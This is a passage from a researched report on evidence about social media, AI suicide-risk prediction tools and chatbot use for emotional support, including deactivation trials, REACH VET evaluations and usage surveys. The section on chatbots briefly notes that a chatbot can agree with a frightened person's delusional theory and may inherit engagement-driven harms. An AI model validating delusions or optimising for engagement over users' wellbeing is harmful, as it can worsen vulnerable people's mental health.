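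Leaving Facebook improved this index by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. Together, the effects are about as large as if four people in a hundred had said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook result is solid. The Instagram result was significant on its own (p = 0.016) but not after the researchers adjusted for all the other outcomes they had tested, most of them political. Allcott and colleagues cite a review of 419 trials in which psychological interventions improved well-being by 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook had a little over a fifth of that effect.

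The Instagram gain was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.11 SD, more than twice the gain in any other group. This matches a common fear about Instagram's effect on young women, but Allcott and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance, and the differences between the four age-and-sex groups could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.06). On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger people.

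The researchers also tracked some participants' phone use. People who left Facebook freed 37 minutes a day and spent about three-quarters of it on other apps, while people who left Instagram freed 20 minutes and spent all of it on other apps. The Instagram group's mood still seems to have improved a little without any extra time offline, which counts against the idea that social media does harm mainly by taking time from sleep or friends. Allcott and colleagues conclude that most of the effect comes from what using Facebook or Instagram is like compared with using other apps.

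Those other apps included TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter, which also recommend what to watch or read. Someone who swaps Instagram for TikTok still uses a recommended feed, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of recommendation. It measures how much worse one app is than the mix of apps that replaces it.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study. Those who did were willing to quit for $25 a week, and probably included few of the people most attached to the platforms. Some of the researchers work for Meta, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. The election may also have affected the results, because participants' mood dipped around it and leaving either platform offset more than half of the dip. But politically active users did not gain significantly more than others, so election news is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

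### Changing the feed and keeping the platform

To isolate the effect of the recommendation system, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change what it shows them. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order, and showed others fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. Stray and colleagues report that none of these changes affected political attitudes, the main focus of those studies. A 2026 experiment that switched X users between the recommended and chronological feeds also focused on politics.

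Stray and colleagues measured well-being in an experiment with 9,386 American adults who installed a browser extension. The extension sent posts from Facebook, Reddit and X to the researchers' server and could change their order before displaying them. The researchers randomly assigned people to the ordinary feed or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative moved posts that showed compassion or curiosity up the feed and moved insults and moral outrage down. Another added news from 95 reputable outlets with a range of political leanings.

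The alternative feeds, which were designed to be good for society, slightly reduced hostility between Republicans and Democrats, by 0.027 SD. Well-being, measured by how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in the past two weeks, changed by −0.003 SD. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 SD worse to 0.03 SD better, and none of the five alternatives had a detectable effect on well-being by itself. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), mainly those who had received the added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

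This is the best available test of whether changing the algorithm changes mood, but the change was mild. The extension worked only on computers, where participants averaged about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites combined. In the 2025 study, phone-tracked Facebook users in the control group averaged 51 minutes a day on the Facebook app alone. The alternative algorithms targeted political hostility, not envy or despair. The experiment also left out teenagers, Instagram and TikTok.

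A small deactivation effect is compatible with large harm from the algorithm or with none, so the two results together don't show that platforms do a little harm and their algorithms none. Suppose that contact with friends on a platform raises mood by 0.10 SD and the platform's ranking lowers it by 0.16 SD. Quitting would then improve mood by 0.06 SD, while a harmless ranking would improve it by 0.16 SD.

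Researchers could settle this by re-ranking young people's feeds on their phones, measuring mood as the main outcome, and recruiting enough participants to study the most distressed separately. Much of the technology exists. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), for instance, describes a system that lets users re-rank their own feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Re-ranking feeds on phones is harder, since Stray and colleagues could not alter mobile apps, and a full test would probably need a platform's cooperation.

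### Australia's minimum age

In December 2025 Australia became the first country to restrict access to social media for a whole age group. Its law requires platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Because the law applies to accounts, a 14-year-old can still watch whatever a platform shows to logged-out users.

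Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Children's own reports suggest a much smaller change. *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by eSafety, the regulator that oversees the law, followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the restrictions to about three months after. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age.

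Psychological distress, well-being, self-esteem, sleep quality and time spent with friends did not change. About two-thirds of the children said the restrictions had made no difference to them. Some activity moved elsewhere. Children reported more messaging and gaming, but not more use of AI chatbots.

These results are very weak evidence on whether social media harms children, because so few of them lost access. Suppose losing an account improves a child's mood by 0.11 SD, the gain that Allcott and colleagues found among young women who left Instagram. If a tenth of children lose their accounts, the average improves by 0.011 SD. With 803 children, and assuming that a child's two scores correlate at about 0.6, the average would have to change by roughly 0.08 SD to pass the strict threshold that eSafety used, so the survey would have missed a real benefit of this size. It also had no comparison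 group, and the first round fell near the end of the Australian school year, so seasonal changes in mood could have hidden an effect or looked like one.

Barnes and colleagues did have a comparison group. They surveyed 408 adolescents and used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just below an age limit with people just above it. The two groups differ little except that the law covers only the younger one, so a sudden jump in social media use at 16 would be an effect of the law. The researchers found no clear jump, and more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms.

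The age limit may have had some effect, since in the raw figures daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. But Barnes and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a gap of 45 percentage points at the age limit, so they could easily have missed one of 10 or 15 points. They did not measure mental health.

Researchers may still learn something from the law that they cannot learn from trials. The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer thought that children without it were missing out. If part of the harm comes from being the only one in a class without an account, a law could remove that harm, while individual abstinence would not. Both teams planned another survey for about a year after the law took effect, but these surveys will be a fair test only if platforms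 have closed many more accounts by then.

### The dispute over teenagers

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a main cause of the rise in distress among teenagers, especially girls, since the early 2010s. He says they replaced play and face-to-face company. The timing fits his argument, since Allcott and colleagues calculate that psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. Braghieri and colleagues' study is the strongest causal evidence for his argument, and the gain among young women who left Instagram also fits it.

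Haidt argues that the small effects found in trials are weak evidence of what would happen if a group of friends all quit together, because a girl who quits alone loses touch with the friends who stay. This is a serious point, and the college study, which measured effects on whole campuses, gives it some support.

The psychologist Candice Odgers reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature* in 2024. She wrote that researchers who looked for large effects had found none, or small and mixed ones. She argued that when social media use and distress are linked over time, the more likely explanation is that troubled teenagers use social media more or differently. The best-known figure on this side comes from *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), in which Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Technology use accounted for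 at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. A teenager whose use is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about 0.06 standard deviations lower on well-being.

Orben and Przybylski's figure is weaker evidence against Haidt than it looks. Surveys of this kind compare heavier and lighter users within a country, and by Geoffrey Rose's reasoning they cannot detect a cause that affects nearly everyone, including light users whose friends are always online. Przybylski and Matti Vuorre also examined Facebook's spread across 72 countries and found no sign that wider adoption went with worse well-being. This partly answers the objection, but countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison could miss a modest harm.

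Correlational surveys are weak evidence, whether or not they find harm. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual observational methods to their own participants and compared the results with those of their experiment. The observational estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions.

The trials indicate that leaving a platform improves adults' mood slightly, and perhaps more for young women, but they do not establish that social media is a main cause of the rise in distress. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the gain from leaving Instagram was about 17% as large as the decline since 2008. Allcott and colleagues warn against treating this as the share of the decline that Instagram caused, because one person leaving for five weeks is very different from everyone adopting it over 15 years. Their participants were also all adults, while the public argument is about 13-year-olds, for whom there is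 hardly any good experimental evidence.

The two sides are also closer than the tone of the argument suggests, since by the earlier arithmetic even a 0.1 SD shift across a generation could add nearly a fifth to the number of probable cases. The practical disagreement is about what to do. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports research suggesting that parents, schools and the age at which children start may matter as much as restricting access.

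### What carries over to chatbots

The social media research is most useful for showing how hard such effects are to measure. Allcott and colleagues needed more than 35,000 participants to get firm estimates of about 0.05 SD, and their result for young women was still tentative. Zhao and colleagues estimated that a break from AI assistants reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD, which is a similar size, but their estimate comes from 625 people. If chatbots affect the average user about as much as social media does, most existing chatbot experiments are too small to detect the effect.

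Researchers also need to track what people do instead of using the technology. Participants in the earlier Facebook trial said they spent more time offline, but when Allcott and colleagues measured phone use in the larger trial, most of the freed time had gone to other apps. Someone who gives up a companion chatbot might likewise turn to a feed, a game or another chatbot, and self-reports will not reliably show which.

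The college study was possible only because Facebook launched in some places before others and someone was already surveying students' mental health. General-purpose chatbots became available in most countries almost at once, so the chance to study their arrival this way has largely gone, but new features could still be studied. If a company released a companion mode or a longer memory to regions in random order, it would create a similar experiment with little extra effort, provided that researchers could link the launch dates to health data.

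The mechanisms carry over less well to chatbots. Social comparison is the leading explanation for harm from Facebook, but a chatbot does not show users their friends' holiday photographs or follower counts. A chatbot also remains just as useful when a user's friends give it up, so the pressure that keeps teenagers on a platform their classmates use is probably weaker. Unlike a feed, however, a chatbot can agree with a frightened person's own theory about the neighbours, or encourage them to see a doctor. The small average effects of social media therefore do not show whether chatbots can worsen delusions or treat depression.

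Companies train both recommended feeds and chatbots partly on signals of what people respond to in the moment: clicks and watch time for feeds, and ratings of replies for chatbots. Chatbots might therefore repeat whatever harm engagement-based ranking has done. Researchers can test that hypothesis on chatbots, but they cannot use feeds to estimate the size of the harm, because experiments have not yet established how much harm engagement-based ranking does.

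## AI screening and risk prediction

Health services use AI models to predict who will become ill or attempt suicide, hoping to reach them in time. Researchers can judge such a tool by how accurately it identifies people at risk, by the care those people then receive, or by their health afterwards. A tool improves a population's mental health only if fewer people come to harm, and few studies measure that. The strongest evidence concerns suicide risk in American health systems.

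### From data to an alert

The two best-studied tools use health records. The model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee uses a patient's age, sex, race, diagnoses, medications, past visits and neighbourhood deprivation, according to *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*. REACH VET, a US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) programme, began with a model that used 61 variables of the same kind, including earlier suicide attempts. Both models use data that is already in tables, such as diagnosis codes. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* describes work on adding information that software extracts from clinicians' notes.

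Questionnaires are simpler, but they depend on what people are willing to disclose. The ninth question of the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. McCarthy, one of the researchers who evaluated REACH VET, reports in the slides *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that at the VA, 72% of suicides occurred among patients whose answer to that question had raised no concern. This is the main argument for using records, which can reveal risk in someone who doesn't disclose it.

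Other tools analyze speech, social media posts or chat messages. Software can measure the pauses in a recording, and a large language model can read a post and estimate how likely its writer is to be depressed. Chatbot companies use such detectors to spot users in distress. These tools can reach people who never see a doctor, though there may be no clinician available to respond.

A health service that uses a risk model has to decide which scores call for action. At Vanderbilt, the model estimates each patient's chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days at check-in and adds it to the record. In clinics that do not screen everyone, a score of 2% or more triggers an alert to the doctor. REACH VET instead scores everyone who has used VA health care in the past two years, once a month, and flags the top 0.1% at each facility, about 6,300 people nationally. A coordinator sees the names on a dashboard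 and contacts each patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and gets in touch with the patient. Flagging by rank keeps the workload predictable, but it also means the number of people flagged does not depend on how many are in danger.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a health service screens 100,000 people, 0.5% of whom will attempt suicide in the period the tool covers. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the tool would flag 10,350 people, of whom 400 would attempt suicide. It would miss another 100 people who would attempt suicide.

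| | Will attempt suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 9,950 | 10,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 89,550 | 89,650 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is 400 ÷ 10,350, or 3.9%. For every true case the tool flags, it flags about 25 people who would not have attempted suicide. The tool still has some use, because a flagged person's risk is nearly eight times the average, but that risk is still small.

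A tool's positive likelihood ratio is its sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate, here 80% ÷ 10% = 8. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result, so the tool's positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the outcome is among the people tested. In a group where 5% will attempt suicide, the same tool would have a positive predictive value of 30%.

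Higher specificity would also help. If it rose to 99% and sensitivity stayed at 80%, the positive predictive value at the original 0.5% would be 29%. But a service that raises the threshold to avoid false alarms also misses more people at risk.

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Specificity was between 91% and 95%, but sensitivity was only about 45% in the studies that followed whole groups of patients. Using the high yearly rates among the patients studied, they estimated positive predictive values of 6% for suicide and about 17% for self-harm that needed hospital treatment. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, even a likelihood ratio of 10 would give a positive predictive value of 0.1%. Spittal and colleagues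 judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, and concluded that the algorithms were no better than the risk scales clinicians had used for decades.

### Whether alerts change care or save lives

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, ran what they believed was the first randomised trial of alerts based on a suicide risk model. They chose three groups of neurology clinics at Vanderbilt because some neurological diseases raise the risk of suicide and the clinics did not screen everyone. Over six months the model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, or 8%. For about half of these, chosen at random, a window popped up on the doctor's screen, while for the rest a notice appeared in the patient's summary panel, where the doctor could easily overlook it.

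Doctors decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the interrupting pop-up and 4% of visits with the notice, so an alert was much more likely to lead to that decision if it interrupted. They recorded an assessment in only 22% of the pop-up visits, about half as many as they had decided to assess. In the same clinics a year earlier, the rate of recorded assessments for similar patients was 8%. The trial had no group without any alert. It measured the care patients received and was far too small to show whether alerts prevent suicide attempts.

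The flagged patients' scores averaged about 3.4%, so about 19 of the 561 would be expected to attempt suicide within 30 days. Their records show no attempts and no new episodes of suicidal thoughts. The alerts cannot explain this, because the patients whose doctors saw only the notice were rarely assessed and also made no attempts. Some patients may have gone to other hospitals, or the model may have greatly overstated the risk in these clinics. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) had earlier tested the model in 77,973 patients and found that its accuracy varied between clinical settings and that it needed adjusting before use in a new one.

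REACH VET has run across the whole VA health system since 2017, but the VA did not randomise it. Simply comparing patients before and after the model flagged them would overstate the programme's benefit, because people tend to enter the top 0.1% of predicted risk during a crisis and many would have recovered anyway. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) therefore measured how flagged patients changed from the six months before flagging to the six months after, and subtracted the change among patients just below the cut-off. They then ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and subtracted the equivalent difference for those years.

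The share of patients with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points among flagged patients and by 4 points among those just below the cut-off, a gap of 6 points. This gap was already 4 points before the programme, so the programme's apparent effect was 2 points. Adjusting for age and sex raised this estimate to 5 points, a surprisingly large change from adjusting for only two variables. McCarthy and colleagues also found that trends in attempts had differed slightly between the groups before anyone was flagged. The programme probably reduced attempts, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

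The evidence on care is stronger, but the effects are modest. Over six months, flagged patients completed about 0.3 more outpatient appointments than they otherwise would have, and more of them received a new safety plan (a written list of steps to take in a crisis).

*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) followed patients for up to two years and found no detectable fall in deaths. At 24 months, the programme's estimated effect was an 8% lower risk of suicide, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. Dent and colleagues calculated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. They also suggest that the programme may suit some patients better than others, since people who die by suicide tend to be older,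 more often male and in worse physical health than those who survive an attempt.

In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) reconstructed the model's scores for five months in 2018. On average, the model flagged 3.4 of the roughly 179 veterans in VA care who died by suicide in the 30 days after scoring. Saving everyone in the flagged group would therefore have reduced suicides in that month by only 2%. The other deaths came from the far larger group that the model rated lower, as Geoffrey Rose's principle would predict.

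*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a stronger test in three large American health systems. The trial adds a risk model to the sites' usual procedure, which may stop if a patient skips the PHQ-9 or denies having suicidal thoughts. Every clinic eventually gets the model, but in random order, so clinics still waiting serve as the comparison group.

### A chatbot that refers people to care

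Some tools aim to bring in people who would not otherwise ask for help. Limbic Access is a chatbot on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies, which offers free psychological treatment for anxiety and depression in England. People can refer themselves to the service without seeing a doctor. The chatbot collects their details, gives them the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 questionnaires, and attaches the answers to the referral for the clinician who will assess them.

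Habicht and colleagues compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar services that used an online form, over the three months before and the three months after the launch. Referrals rose 17.5% in the chatbot services, from 30,690 to 36,070, and 6% in the others, from 30,425 to 32,240, according to the counts in *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, the Mental Elf's independent review of their 2024 paper. The review itself gives the first increase as 15%. If the chatbot services would otherwise also have grown by 6%, the chatbot brought in about 3,500 extra referrals, or 250 per service. Waiting times did not get noticeably longer.

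The increase was larger among groups that services often struggle to reach. In the chatbot services, referrals rose by 40% among Black people and 39% among Asian people, compared with 4% and 8% in the comparison services. Among nonbinary people they rose by 179%, compared with a 5% fall, though percentages this large usually come from small numbers. In feedback, people from gender minorities were more likely than others to mention that no human was involved. This supports the argument that people will tell a machine things they would hide from a person, and in these services what they disclosed led directly to professional care.

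In one study of the chatbot Limbic Access, services chose whether to adopt it, so those that did may also have been making other efforts to attract patients. That study measured access to care, not health. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* (Ni and Jia, 2026) lists another study, in which recovery rates rose from 47.1% before services introduced the chatbot to 48.9% afterwards. If the chatbot caused the whole increase, that would be 18 more recoveries for every 1,000 people treated. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, a study of the same product, discloses that some of its researchers developed and sell it.

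More referrals do not guarantee more treatment. Before the chatbot, people from ethnic minorities in south London were less likely than white British people to refer themselves, according to *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* (IAPT is the service's former name). Most minority groups were also less likely to get an assessment once referred, and less likely to start treatment once assessed. A chatbot on a website can help only with the referral. Wigmore reports for City St George's, University of London, that Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing who wrote a commentary on Habicht's study, said researchers still need to find out whether easier access leads to good treatment and better outcomes.

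### Whether more complex models predict better

Ettman and Galea's doubts about AI and suicide prediction rest on a study that measured only accuracy. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) used records of 25.8 million visits by 3.1 million people in seven American health systems. It compared a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that adds up weighted risk factors, with neural networks, random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees) and mixtures of the two. The logistic regression used about 100 predictors, while the other models used about 1,500 that recorded in detail when each diagnosis or prescription occurred.

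Researchers usually summarise accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who later has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. For suicide attempts within 90 days of a mental health visit, the simple model scored 0.848 and the best complex one 0.858. About 650 of every 100,000 visits were followed by an attempt. If clinicians acted on the highest-scoring 1% of visits, the simple model would flag about 104 of those 650 and the complex one about 118.

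A high AUC can therefore coexist with many missed cases and false alarms, as the table shows for several models.

| Model | Outcome | How common it was | Cases the model flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model (Shortreed and colleagues) | Attempt within 90 days | 0.65% of visits | 16% | 10% |
| Best complex model (Shortreed and colleagues) | Attempt within 90 days | 0.65% of visits | 18% | 11% |
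| REACH VET (Harris and colleagues) | Suicide within 30 days | 0.003% of patients | 2% | 0.05% |
| REACH VET (Harris and colleagues) | Attempt or suicide within 30 days | 0.036% of patients | 14% | 5% |
| TransformEHR (in Spittal and colleagues' review) | Suicide within 180 days, psychiatric inpatients | 0.1% of patients | 45% | 1.6% |

REACH VET's positive predictive value for suicide is very low, but no model could score well on that measure with 6,300 people flagged and about 180 suicides a month. Even a model that found every case would reach only 2.8%. The positive predictive value for attempts and deaths together is a fairer guide, since the programme aims to prevent both.

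Two studies from 2026 also found that more complex models add little. *Predictive Modeling of Suicidal Ideation in US Veterans* used a national survey to test whether models could identify veterans who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The first two questions of the PHQ-9 alone achieved an AUC of 0.80. Machine learning models achieved 0.78 to 0.83 with nine variables that clinics usually have, and 0.85 to 0.88 with 32 variables. *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* compared seven algorithms in young people with depression. Deep learning and random forests lost accuracy when the researchers tested them on patients from elsewhere, while a combination of simpler methods stayed accurate. The 10% of patients that this combination rated at highest risk had a suicide attempt rate of 20%, compared with 3.6% among the rest. By those figures,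 about six in ten attempts still came from the patients it rated lower.

Language models might do better because they can use information that tabular data leaves out, such as a nurse's remark that a patient has stopped seeing friends. A 2025 study applied TransformEHR to veterans in psychiatric hospitals. The model uses the same type of neural network as large language models but reads health records. It flagged nearly half of the patients who died by suicide, which is good by the standards of the table, but more than 98% of its alarms were false. Spittal and colleagues calculate that, at a base rate of 0.5%, a model would need a likelihood ratio of 50 to reach a positive predictive value of 20%. The pooled likelihood ratios in their review were between 6.5 and 9.9.

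Studies of text can also overstate how well a screening tool would perform in practice. In a British study from 2019, software that read clinical notes had a positive predictive value of 61% for self-harm, but the researchers had assembled a sample in which a fifth of the patients had harmed themselves. With the same sensitivity (63%) and specificity (90%) in a population where 0.5% will do so, the positive predictive value would be about 3%. The same correction applies to a language model tested on posts if half of them come from depressed people. The model may also perform well partly because the depressed writers mention their diagnosis, which people who have not yet sought help cannot do.

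### Bias between groups

A model learns from the records of people who received care. If doctors tend to miss depression in some group, its members will have fewer diagnoses on file, and the model will underestimate their risk.

REACH VET drew this kind of criticism in March 2024, when the charity Disabled American Veterans warned that the model took male veterans as its baseline and ignored military sexual trauma, a risk factor that particularly affects women, according to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024). *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the suicide rate among women veterans had risen by 24% between 2020 and 2021, nearly four times the increase among men. In June 2025, the VA replaced the model with a version that includes military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, and leaves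 out race and ethnicity. Its developers trained it on records of more than 7 million veterans, with 650 predictors, and report that it finds more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*.

A model that leaves out race can still be unfair. Other variables, such as where someone lives, can stand in for race, and if risk differs between groups for reasons the model's variables don't capture, the model will misjudge risk for some groups. Checking accuracy in each group is a better safeguard. Shortreed and colleagues did this and found similar results by race, ethnicity and sex. But such checks depend on good data, and in the Vanderbilt trial, race or ethnicity was missing from the records of 41% of the patients.

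Developers can also retrain a model for a group it works poorly for, but the gains may be small. Veterans who have recently been in prison or in court have one of the highest suicide rates in the VA system. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* reports that a version trained on these veterans alone would correctly identify about five more of them a month. The retrained model predicted more suicide attempts but no additional deaths.

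### False alarms and privacy

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. If an alert leads a doctor to ask one more question, a positive predictive value of 4% may be acceptable, since the question takes a minute and doesn't harm most patients. If it leads to a hospital admission, 24 unnecessary admissions for each justified one would be indefensible. Doctors also tire of alerts and start dismissing them, and Walsh and colleagues note that clinicians prefer alerts that don't interrupt their work, even though they know they will often miss them.

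Defenders of risk models argue that some programmes are worth running even with many false alarms. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation in which follow-up calls and contact were cost-effective with a test that caught only 17% of cases at a specificity of 95%. They object that such a test leaves most people in danger without the extra help, and that a "low risk" label may falsely reassure their clinicians. The objection is strongest when a service uses the score to ration care. REACH VET adds outreach for the people it flags without withdrawing care from the rest, although the outreach takes staff time that might otherwise go to other patients.

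Privacy is harder to weigh because the harm is less visible. The VA scores more than 6 million patients a month. At Vanderbilt, an ethics board allowed the trial to run without patients' consent, because asking for it would have prompted a conversation about suicide and spoiled the comparison. In both cases the information stayed within a health system that already held it. A company that scans posts or private messages, however, makes a new and sensitive judgement about someone who never asked for medical advice. Ettman and Galea worry that others could exploit knowledge of a person's mental state, but accept that precise data can also bring help to a caller in crisis sooner. Scanning messages may also be less accurate, since people who know they are being monitored for distress may stop writing about it.

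### Who responds to the alerts

In the worked example, 10,350 people need follow-up. At half an hour each, the assessments would take about 5,200 hours, roughly a year's work for three full-time clinicians. A well-staffed city could manage this, but at the global median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, each worker would have about 800 extra assessments to do before treating anyone.

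If the service copes with the assessments and its help prevents one in five of the attempts among the people it flags, it would prevent 80 of the 500 attempts. That 16% reduction would be a major achievement for any suicide prevention programme, and each prevented attempt would require about 130 assessments. If nobody follows up, the model prevents no attempts, however accurate it is. REACH VET had coordinators at every facility, and McCarthy reports that by September 2021 clinicians were trying to contact 99% of flagged patients and reaching 89% of those. Few health systems have staff set aside for this follow-up.

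Spittal and colleagues recommend that everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm, whatever their risk score, get a proper assessment of their needs and an aftercare programme of proven benefit, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or brief follow-up contact. This avoids missing people whom a model would rate as low risk, and it suits a group that is fairly small and already in contact with services. It does not help the VA choose which of its 6 million patients to telephone in a given month, and many people who die by suicide have never been to hospital for self-harm.

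## Surveys and long-term panels: who uses AI and how they fare

Health records cover only people who have reached a clinic, so researchers have to survey others to learn how many talk to a chatbot about their problems. Estimates for American adults range from one in ten to more than half.

### How many people turn to chatbots for support

The lowest estimate for adults comes from the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which asked a random sample of adults what they use chatbots for. The highest comes from a survey for George Mason University, reported in OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) gives an estimate between the two, but covers only adults who use the internet. Dorit Hadar Shoval's study,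 reported in Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026), covers only adults who already use generative AI.

Three surveys cover young Americans. HealthDay (2025) describes one by Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and colleagues, and the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) gives the results of a later one from *JAMA Pediatrics*. Allem and colleagues published the third in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026. In Germany, Diel, Weber and colleagues questioned patients at their first visit to a university hospital's psychotherapy clinic for *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026).

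| Source | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots for emotional support | 10% |
| Elon University | US adults who use the internet | Significant emotional or social use of chatbots | 27% |
| OPEN MINDS | 507 US adults, December 2025 | Use chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 53.6% |
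| Gawel | Adults who use generative AI | Used it for emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help | Nearly a third |
| HealthDay | 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 | Used generative AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| Center for Deployment Psychology | 1,009 American adolescents and young adults, 2025 | Used chatbots for mental health advice | 19.2% |
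| Allem and colleagues | 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 | Used chatbots for emotional support, ever and in the past month | 34% and 27% |
| Diel and colleagues | 812 German psychotherapy outpatients | Ever consulted a chatbot about mental health | 30.1% |

The estimates differ partly because some are shares of all adults and others are shares of chatbot users. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues. If nearly a third of those users sought mental health support, as in Hadar Shoval's study, that would be about 16% of all adults, which is much closer to Pew's 10%.

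Survey answers also depend on wording. Someone who asked a chatbot how to sleep before an exam may not think of that as "emotional support", which implies leaning on the chatbot, but could honestly agree that they had used it to manage stress. The period a question covers matters too, since lifetime questions count people who tried a chatbot once. Among the German patients who said how often they had consulted one in the past three months, 32% had done so only once and 14% had done so daily.

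The surveys also reach different people. Pew mails invitations to a random sample of home addresses. Its margin of error is small but accounts only for chance variation in who is sampled. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a later report from the same panel, gives a cumulative response rate of 3%, counting everyone who declined or dropped out at any stage as a non-respondent. Weighting the answers by traits such as age and education helps only if respondents and non-respondents are otherwise similar.

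Even estimates of ordinary use disagree. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults surveyed in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week. Three months earlier, Pew had found that only about half used chatbots at all. Adoption is very unlikely to have grown that fast, so the surveys probably reached different people or led them to count different things as AI.

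Growth explains part of the difference among young people. The rise from 13.1% to 19.2% between the two surveys of adolescents and young adults is unlikely to be due to chance, though the questions may have differed. Estimates for narrower age groups are rough. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (2025), the earlier survey, found that 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21 had sought advice, but this is based on only 147 people. The margin of error is about seven points either way, even before accounting for weighting.

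Between a tenth and a sixth of American adults, and between a fifth and a third of young adults, had probably used a chatbot for emotional support by 2026. These figures are compatible with the much lower share of conversations on personal matters, about 3% in Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment, because surveys count people. Someone who seeks comfort from a chatbot twice a year is counted as a user in a survey but contributes very few messages to a log.

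### Who these users are and what they think of the effect

Surveys give some support to the idea that people tell chatbots things they would hide from others. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 18% of American adults said they used chatbots to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about, and 22% said they used them for health because they were cheap or free. Fifteen percent used them to help decide whether to see a doctor, but Kikuchi and colleagues did not ask what they decided.

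Chatbots also reach people who are already in contact with the health system. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) reports that young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had 1.9 times the odds of using a chatbot for advice. If 17% of the others used one, for example, about 28% of those who had spoken to a physician would. Chatbots may therefore supplement care more often than they substitute for missing care, at least among young Americans.

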